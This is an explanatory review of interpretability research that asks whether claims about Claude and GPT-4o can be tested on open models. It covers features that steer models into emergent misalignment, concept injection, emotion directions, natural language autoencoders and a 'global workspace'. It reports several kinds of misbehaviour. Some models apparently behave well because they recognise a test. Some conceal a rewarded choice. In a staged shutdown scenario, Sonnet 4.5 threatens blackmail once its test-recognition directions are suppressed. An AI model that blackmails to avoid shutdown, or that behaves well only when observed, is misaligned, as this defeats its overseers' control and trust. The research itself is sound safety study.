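
Vetter and colleagues read the labels of the top 200 features and picked between 25 and 39 per model, 126 in all. For each feature, they steered the model and asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. A judge model scored the 240 answers. Like OpenAI, they allowed at most 10% incoherent answers.

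| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, best feature | Misaligned answers, best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) worked. The bar was fairly low, since the weakest of these caused misalignment in 4% of answers, and 17 of the 25 reached 10%. The Gemma 3 feature that reached 62% responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an evil or uncensored character, much like the toxic persona in GPT-4o. That gap is far too large to be chance, because the standard error on 62% of 240 answers is about 3 points, though it would be larger if the eight questions differ a lot. Llama's lead of 2 points could easily be noise. A Llama model fine-tuned on security advice reached 27%,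 with 18% incoherent answers.

A feature can cause more misalignment than fine-tuning does even if fine-tuning does not work through that feature, so the researchers also tested subtracting features from the misaligned models. Subtracting the 62% feature cut misaligned answers from 35% to 5% in the Gemma 3 model trained on medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on legal advice. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut misaligned answers to 1% or less in all three misaligned models. In Qwen, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably reverse it.

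The Bonn group also found a counterpart to OpenAI's assistant latent. Features for safety, refusal and assistant identity became weaker after bad training. Turning up a Llama feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 23% to under 2% in the medical model. These results, from models that anyone can download, support the idea that bad training weakens the usual assistant persona as well as strengthening a villainous one.

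### Was the search blind?

Vetter and colleagues chose their candidates partly by looking for what Wang and colleagues, and Arditi and Chen, had already reported. Their criteria favoured labels about jailbreaks, uncensored characters, toxic content, manipulation and mockery. Features with other labels were mostly not tested, so the successful features were likely to fit those descriptions. Their resemblance to OpenAI's features is therefore weaker evidence than the success of steering.

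Features picked by their labels produced more misaligned answers than features picked at random. The group drew 50 random features per model from the same lists of features that had become more active, and steered the model with each. The highest rate of misaligned answers for each random feature averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2 and in Llama, and 0.20% in Qwen. For the hand-picked features, the averages were 4.6% in Gemma 2, 2.2% in Llama and 3.3% in Qwen. The paper gives no such figures for Gemma 3, the model with the most dramatic result.

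So steering does not produce villains with just any feature. But the baseline can't rule out a few effective features of some other kind. If a list of 200 features contained four effective ones that nobody had picked, a random draw of 50 would miss all four about 31% of the time.

In all four models, ranking features by how much more active they had become did not predict how strongly they could steer the model. This agrees with OpenAI's results, where the final ten features were scattered as far down as rank 573, and with Dupre la Tour and Mossing's reason for switching to attribution. The cut-off at 200 in both open-model studies may therefore have excluded effective features, as it would have excluded six of OpenAI's ten.

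The two open-model studies found some of the same features. Three of the four successful Llama features, and one of the five for Qwen, were among those that Arditi and Chen had highlighted. Both groups used the same SAEs at the same layers and looked for labels that suggested misalignment, which made overlap more likely. The overlap shows that the result is stable across training data and evaluation methods, but not that another SAE dictionary would contain the same features.

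Arditi and Chen's experiments are a more independent check on OpenAI's findings than their feature labels are, because they ran the experiments before they knew OpenAI's results. They wrote the post afterwards, adopted OpenAI's term "misaligned persona", and had Claude rate each feature for its relevance to misalignment.

Someone could run a blinder test by steering an open model with every feature on the shortlist, grading the answers, and reading the labels only at the end, as OpenAI did with its 1,000 candidates. At the speeds the Bonn group reports, testing 200 features at one steering strength would take 130 to 300 hours of computing for a 7–9B model and 600 to 1,000 hours for Gemma 3 27B, which is a lot for a university group but feasible.

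### Finding the direction without an SAE

All three studies depend on SAEs, so a study that doesn't use them is a more independent check. Anna Soligo and co-authors (2025) took a misaligned model's average activations over its bad answers and subtracted its average over its good answers. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from several models that had become misaligned through different training made them behave better.

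Edward Turner and co-authors (2025), whose models Soligo's group built on, had shown that emergent misalignment occurs in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, so a model can show the effect without becoming incoherent. These models are public, and OpenAI recommends them to other researchers.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists Soligo's result among several that point to the same conclusion. It also cites a study in which training on different narrow tasks changed overlapping parts of a model's parameters. It argues that bad fine-tuning uses persona directions the model already has, and tests this by intervening on those directions, including removing them during fine-tuning.

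This evidence strongly suggests that a small number of directions account for much of the effect in open models, but it is weaker evidence of what those directions represent. A vector computed from the difference between bad and good answers will push a model towards bad answers whether it represents a villain, a sarcastic tone or a general disregard for the user. The evidence for the "persona" interpretation comes mostly from the texts that activate SAE latents and from what reasoning models write about themselves.

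### Text by humans does not reliably cause it

If the persona features come from pre-training, it should be possible to find the kind of text that produced them, and perhaps to use that text to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues tried both. The training data of the four models they studied is not public, so they used a million web documents from an open collection. They took 23 of the features that had caused misalignment and ranked the documents by each feature's average activation.

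The documents that activated the features most strongly included descriptions of villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects. Many came from fan sites, blogs and political opinion pages. This shows what the features respond to, but it doesn't show that these documents created them.

For three of the features, one each from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama, the researchers turned the top documents into training examples. They used a model to write a question that each document could answer and to remove web clutter from the text while keeping the human wording. Fine-tuning on these examples did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

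The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers, using each document only as a starting point. These examples did cause misalignment, with up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned and less than 10% incoherent. Examples derived from the Gemma 3 feature also caused misalignment in Gemma 2. When the researchers started from random documents instead, Gemma 3 reached only 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format. They don't know whether the effect depends on the question-and-answer form or on something about text written by models.

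OpenAI had seen much the same in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on human-written code and answers, good or bad, produced some misaligned responses, along with a lot of incoherence. Once the team set a limit on incoherence, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset. The team thinks this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, but does not rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause it.

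The human documents also complicate the early-warning idea. Before trying the question-and-answer versions, the Bonn group fine-tuned models on each feature's top 1,000 documents in raw form. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight it rose enough to enter the top 200, yet the raw documents did not cause coherent misalignment either. In these open models, a persona feature can therefore become more active without the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent stayed fairly inactive after training on human data, so it would not have raised a false alarm there. Only OpenAI can test whether it would do so after training on other harmless data.

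## Can outsiders test claims about Claude's introspection and unspoken thoughts?

Between October 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic published four studies of what Claude represents internally but may not write down. Each makes a general claim about how language models work, which other researchers can test on open models, and other claims about only particular versions of Claude.

| Study | Main Claude models | Testable in an open model | Only Anthropic can check |
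|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | Opus 4.1 and eight others | Whether a model can report a concept that researchers added to its activations | The 20% success rate of Opus 4.1 |
| Emotion concepts | Sonnet 4.5 | Whether directions for emotions exist and change behaviour | Whether they change how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves |
| Natural language autoencoders | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Whether the descriptions match known facts about a text | How often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so |
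| Global workspace | Sonnet 4.5 | Whether a small set of directions carries the steps of silent reasoning | Whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a blackmail test because it recognised the test |

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A model's answer to "What are you thinking about?" is weak evidence about its internals, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore planted a known concept first, so that the question had a right answer. Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the Haiku papers, calls this concept injection. It has four steps:

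1. Ask the model "Tell me about" each of 50 random words and record the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply begins.
2. Subtract the average over other words. The remainder is the word's concept vector.
3. Explain to the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, ask whether it detects one, and add the concept vector while it replies.
4. Have Claude Sonnet 4 grade the reply. It counts as a success if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before using the word.

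Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, it claimed to detect a thought in 0 of 100 trials, so its actual false-alarm rate is very likely below 3%. The 20% is the best result over many settings, so a new test would probably find a slightly lower rate.

In most failures, the model simply denied detecting an injected thought. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." He cautions that the setting is unnatural, that he has not identified the mechanism, and that the model may make up much of what it adds about its experience.

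A simpler explanation is that injection makes the model more likely to answer yes. Steering makes a model talk about the added concept, as it did with Golden Gate Claude, so a bias towards "yes" might be enough to produce "Yes, I detect a thought about bread". Requiring the model to claim detection before it names the word does little to rule this out, because "yes" comes first in any natural answer.

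Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and the share of yes answers did not rise. He also tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it had detected nothing, in case it was claiming detection only to mention the word. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

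These controls can't rule out a shift that affects only answers to questions about the model's own state, and another of his experiments suggests there may be one. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining injection, yes answers rose from 20% to 42% under injection. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Vogel found the detection effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 2025, and Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found it in other open models. Lederman and Mahowald examined a rival explanation called probability matching, in which the model infers that something is wrong because the injection makes the prompt look improbable. They also found that the models could tell that something had happened but often made up what it was.

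Lindsey's own data fit this. When injected with random vectors that stand for no known concept, at a high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) partly addresses the worry about yes answers. The researchers added the concept vector only while Qwen-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, so the vector could not directly influence the words of a later answer, though it could still act through the stored results that later tokens read. The effect persisted, and it also appeared in two larger models. When the prompt included a document favourable to introspection, accuracy reached 88.6% in Qwen-72B but fell from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama-70B. The researchers released their code, so anyone can investigate why.

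There is therefore fairly good evidence that some models can detect a disturbance, but weaker evidence that they can identify it. Lindsey also found that Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than older Claude models and suggested that introspection may improve with capability. However, the Llama result shows that scores can change a lot depending on the prompt.

### Emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and co-authors at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted a model to write stories about characters feeling a given emotion, without using the emotion word or its synonyms, and derived a direction for each emotion from the stories.

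*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the team's findings. The directions generalise across contexts, and related emotions have similar directions. The directions differ mainly along axes that roughly match pleasantness and intensity. Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering with the directions changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. The team calls these states functional emotions and does not claim that Claude feels anything.

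Anthropic did not release the stories, so *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the protocol instead, to test how much of the evidence requires a language model. For comparison, it used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context, and averaged the vectors of all the words in a text.

These averages were enough to decode the emotion, even on new topics. When the researchers removed every comment containing an emotion word or synonym from one dataset, the decoding score was still 0.78 to 0.81, about 0.01 lower than before. Emotions can be decoded without being named because related words remain. Anthropic's example story for "desperate", about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, never uses the word but includes many words that often appear near it.

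This makes the decoding results much less convincing. It doesn't affect the steering results, since a list of word vectors has no behaviour to steer. The causal claim is the stronger half of the study, and someone could test it on an open model with new stories, using static vectors as the baseline for decoding.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions the term "functional emotions" because human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas those in Claude are consistent and discrete. In animals, emotion also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, while the representations in Claude only adjust its output. Access to the weights would not settle this dispute, because it is largely about what should count as an emotion.

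### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does the job of an SAE with ordinary text in place of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one activation vector h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and returns a vector ĥ. Training rewards both for bringing ĥ close to h, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

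FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect copy. The NLAs for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require the description to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation comes from a page about Korean court records. The description "Korean court records" gives a squared error of 0.30, and "Korean court records naming King Jungjong" gives 0.25. Training favours the second description because its error is lower, even if the page names no king.

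The Opus 4.6 NLA makes this kind of mistake. Given a text on Korean historical records, it named a source the text did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Its claims about a text's general theme were right more often than its claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

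The two copies could also develop a private code. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A description can still identify an activation without explaining what it represents. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this as the earliest evidence for the objection, which also appears in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

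Readers can catch a false claim about the input by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what Claude was thinking. Such claims may be unreliable because the verbalizer is a full language model and could infer things that the activation does not contain. It also learned its style from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the team had prompted to imagine what a language model reading the text would be thinking about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that they did not study the resulting biases carefully.

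### How often Claude seemed to recognise a test

The best-known NLA result concerns evaluation awareness. For each transcript, the team took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's replies and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grading model checked the descriptions for signs that Opus took the situation for a test. One description with such signs was enough to flag the transcript.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the main rates:

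- 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, where Claude never voiced a suspicion
- 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark
- under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to their use in training

The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude voiced no suspicion. The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

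The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough to flag a transcript. If each description had a 0.5% chance of a false flag, independent of the others, the rule would flag 22% of transcripts. Under 1% of ordinary conversations were flagged, so errors can't be that common there, but they may be more common on benchmark problems. Some descriptions of SWE-bench activations mention the benchmark by name. Opus 4.6 may have recognised it, or the verbalizer may have added the name when describing a vaguer activation.

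The team tried to validate the measure by changing how likely Opus was to suspect a test. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged, but a verbalizer that merely guessed from the subject matter could produce the same result. Steering gave better evidence that the NLA can pick up this state when it is present. Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the rates are useful for comparison, and say that a rate of 20% does not mean Opus believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In a blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own words did.

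One finding has stronger support because the team could check it against training data, not just activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

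Customers could try part of another experiment themselves. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions mentioned it. The team reports in an appendix that the behaviour does not appear to replicate on the public API and is sensitive to sampling settings.

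### NLAs for open models

Anthropic released its training code and several trained NLAs for open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demo. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Half of the training activations for the open models' NLAs come from chats, compared with about 5% for Claude's.

The most useful outside test so far is on Qwen3-8B. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) chose three attributes that a model might infer from a text but not state when asked. One was which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. The paper asked Qwen3-8B to name the attribute from either the text itself or the NLA's descriptions of four to eight random activations from it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The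 right answers were known, so this is evidence that NLAs can bring out information that a model doesn't state.

Anthropic also reports, from informal checks, that an NLA trained on one version of Claude works on related versions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this outside the company in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They could reuse an NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. When they fed in activations built by adding and subtracting words to form analogies, the descriptions mostly named the target and rarely the subtracted word.

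### Words that Claude is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that Claude could put into words, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer changes the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

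- J(l) = average of ∂h(final, q) / ∂h(l, p), over positions p and q with q ≥ p
- score of token t ≈ u(t) · J(l) h(l, p)

Here h(l, p) is the residual stream at layer l and position p, and u(t) is the fixed vector the model uses to score token t. If "spider" has a high score, activations like this one tend to make the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The team calls combinations of a few such word directions, usually up to 25, the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

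In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one changed the answer to rugby. The team acknowledges that the method builds in some link between the lens and the answer. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer.

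The researchers also split whole concept vectors, made as in Lindsey's study, into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. In the task of naming a chosen item, swapping that part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently when the researchers removed the most active J-space contents, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

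The paper also returns to concept injection. When the researchers began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, Claude's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while Claude was reading the question. When they injected a word direction while it was reading, Claude reported the injected word in most trials. This helps explain how a model names a concept, but not how it notices one, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection.

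Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory is a shared channel that makes information conscious by broadcasting it across the brain. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They describe the lens as approximate, partly because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### A replication with mixed results

Anthropic published invited comments alongside the paper. Two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. Their commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), calls the finding a landmark but points to differences from the human brain. The J-space seems to hold more than the three or four items of human working memory, and it lacks the brain's sustained recurrent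 activity. Dehaene and Naccache also wanted better evidence that concepts enter the J-space all at once, and Anthropic added analyses in response.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tested the claims on an open model. Using an advance draft, he and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short prompts.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
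|---|---|
| Swapping a concept before the model reports it | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Multilingual and typo tests | Replicated |
| Recalling a fact through an intermediate step | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step |
| Rhyming and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for a working memory in language models compelling, but some of the more striking demonstrations did not replicate. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, which is the main reason to think the model uses that step. Nanda suspects he failed to reproduce this because his questions were too easy, since pairs such as France and Paris may be related in a simple way. He thinks the rhyming and arithmetic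 failures may have come from mistakes or a weaker model. The rhyming failure also fits the earlier studies, in which most open models had no planning site like the one reported in Haiku.

The method takes little compute to try. Nanda's team ran it on a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen in about an hour on eight Nvidia chips, though without careful checks. Anthropic released code, and Neuronpedia has a demo for open models.

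Outsiders are worse placed to check the study's most worrying claim. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never blackmailed him, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda points out a more mundane possibility, which is that suppressing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, and whether a model writes that it is being tested strongly affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed even when it voiced no suspicion. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations in an open model that behaves the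 same way.

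## When does a result in an open model tell us about a closed one?

Replications in open models are evidence about Claude or GPT-4o only by analogy. The argument is that if researchers find a mechanism in several open-weight models, and a closed model behaves much as those models do, the closed model probably has the mechanism too. The same reasoning makes a developer's report more believable when other groups have seen something similar in Llama or Gemma. The strength of the argument depends on how similar the models are internally.

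### What the argument assumes

Interpretability researchers study a few models but usually want to draw conclusions about models in general. In most sciences, researchers would do this by studying a representative sample. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott describes a model by its architecture (including its size), its training data and the random values its weights started from. The more alike two models are in these respects, the more reason there is to expect a finding about one to hold for the other. Outsiders often don't know even the size of a closed model, and they know little about the training that turned it into an assistant.

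It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism. There is no reason to expect the third attention head in layer 5 of one model to do the same job as the third head in layer 5 of another. Two circuits could match in what they do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other parts, or which region of weight space they occupy. Trott tested timing and position for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds of each of four small Pythia models, an open research family trained on the same data. At every size, the heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position varied much more, especially between sizes.

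Other work has found similar algorithms in models of different sizes, and even in both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites these results as a reason not to require an exact match between components. A result in an open model can therefore make it plausible that Claude uses a similar algorithm, but it gives little indication of which layer or head is responsible.

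### Similar answers do not guarantee similar internals

The argument treats behaviour as a clue to what is inside. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examined how good a clue it is, for models that compute probabilities from a final vector z and one fixed vector u(t) per token:

P(t) = exp(z · u(t)) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z · u(s)) over all tokens s

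If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their final vectors span the whole space, then those vectors are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. A researcher could then translate any direction in one model's last layer into a direction in the other's.

The outputs of separately trained models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly identical outputs while arranging z very differently. Their proof starts with a model in which every token vector u(t) has the same length and z always points closest to the vector of the right token. They build a second model by shuffling which token gets which vector and moving z to match, so "Paris" might be next to "Lyon" in the first model and next to "seven" in the second. As the token vectors get longer, both models put almost all the probability on the right token,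 so their outputs become nearly identical, but the arrangements of z stay as different as before.

This matters in practice, because the team also found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had quite different representations. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, which mildly supports comparing large models with each other. But the theorem covers only the last layer. Two models could compute the same z in different ways, so even if their outputs were identical, we couldn't tell whether a model used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

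### Do different models learn the same features?

Outputs alone are weak evidence of how similar two models are internally, but there is direct evidence that trained networks resemble each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) surveys many examples and proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, a large closed model should resemble large open ones more closely than small models resemble each other.

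Researchers still disagree about whether models' representations become more similar as the models get larger. Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are no more alike, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for that. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the upward trend for measures of overall geometry, but the trend survived for measures of whether two models place the same items next to each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) then showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall geometry, so they regard the question as open.

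Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two open models and paired each SAE feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. They then checked whether features that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. The paired features matched far better than randomly paired ones, especially in the middle layers. However, several of the model pairs were closely related, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the team dropped feature pairs that shared no keyword among their top tokens. The scores cover only the matched features and don't show how many had no match.

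It is hard to know why a feature reported in a closed model has no match in an open one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. With 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features were shared. If an SAE for Llama lacks a feature that Anthropic reported in Claude, the models may differ, or the two SAEs may have divided up similar activations in different ways.

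A crosscoder avoids some of this trouble by learning one dictionary for two models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with most of the dictionary shared and a small part reserved for each model. To test the shared part, they took a sycophancy steering vector found in Llama with other researchers' methods, looked up the shared features closest to it, and combined the matching Qwen directions. Adding the combined direction to Qwen made it sycophantic in much the same way.

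The reserved parts also contained meaningful features. Qwen had one for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and in a second comparison OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. These features probably reflect the training data and rules each developer chose. Many safety behaviours may also reflect those choices, so an open model is a less reliable guide to how Claude refuses a request than to how Claude represents bridges.

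The stage of processing matters too. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 open models on 800 reasoning problems, using this score:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The score compares two models' activations on the same problems. It is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same way and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Each model was split at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. The average score was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This suggests that how a model encodes a question is more likely to carry over to another model than how it turns the question into an answer.

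Even the high score should be interpreted cautiously, because in the same comparison pairs of untrained random networks scored 0.864 and pairs of trained ones scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training.

### Measuring a surrogate from outside

All of these comparisons need activations from both models. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, asked what an outsider can measure when the closed model returns only log-probabilities. They used tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as "true" and "false". Subtracting one answer's log-probability from the other's removes log S, the term that all tokens share, which leaves

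ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · u(true) − z · u(false) = z · v, where v = u(true) − u(false)

The log-odds ℓ is the length of z's projection onto v times the length of v, which is fixed for a given model and pair of answers. The researchers added up several spellings of each answer, such as "true" and "True", so the equation is a close approximation.

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. If the final vector changes by Δz, the log-odds change by

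Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. This change is the sentence's attribution. For example, with invented numbers, suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.05, so ℓ = ln 18, or 2.89. Without a certain sentence the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, and ℓ is 0.22. The sentence's attribution is 2.67, so most of the model's preference for "true" depended on it.

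Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of surrogate fidelity. Each is an r², the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when a straight-line fit predicts one list perfectly from the other, and 0 when the fit doesn't help at all.

- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds over all prompts.
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions over all deleted sentences or words.
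- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal measurements, such as the size of Δz, its alignment with v (cos θ), or how much attention each sentence gets. It needs the weights of both models.
- Cross-level fidelity uses an internal measurement in the surrogate to predict the attributions of the target, and needs only the surrogate's weights.

They tested eleven models on four benchmarks: BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions). They ran four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B themselves and treated the other six as closed. Three of these six were larger Llamas, which have public weights but which the team used through an API. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were actually closed, so in half of the 30 open-to-closed pairs, the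 model treated as closed has public weights.

### How well did open models predict closed ones?

The BoolQ test used 3,270 questions and 27,516 sentence deletions. The team repeated it with 10,000 single-word deletions. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

| BoolQ measure | Open to open | Open to closed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Attribution, deleting sentences | 0.40 | 0.40 |
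| Attribution, deleting words | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Size of Δz | 0.84 | Needs the weights |
| Alignment of Δz with v | 0.20 | Needs the weights |
| Average attention | 0.90 | Needs the weights |
| Surrogate's attention predicting target's attribution | 0.005 | 0.001 |

An open model's attributions accounted for about 40% of the variation in a closed model's. Randomness in the APIs explains very little of the shortfall, since repeated runs would still allow an r² of at least 0.91. Most of the agreement remained when only sentences of the passage were deleted, so it isn't just an effect of every model reacting strongly to the loss of the question. The open-to-closed median was then 0.37, while shuffling attributions between comparable sentences gave about 0.02 over all pairs.

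The attention results in the table are the clearest reason for caution. The open models attended to much the same sentences, but this is weak evidence that they work in the same way, because attention barely predicted which sentences pushed a model towards an answer. Other internal measurements did better. On passage sentences, the size of Δz in an open model accounted for 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, but it did not account for their direction. Chlenski and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits, so their results can't show directly whether those transfer.

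Their abstract says that models with the same answer often disagree on why. That is partly an effect of pooling "true" and "false" questions. If both models are usually right, their log-odds form one cluster for each answer, and the gap between the clusters produces a high r² even if the numbers within each cluster match poorly. An attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so most of this gap cancels. The open-to-closed medians change a lot when the researchers look at one correct answer at a time:

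| BoolQ prompts | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.43 | 0.39 |
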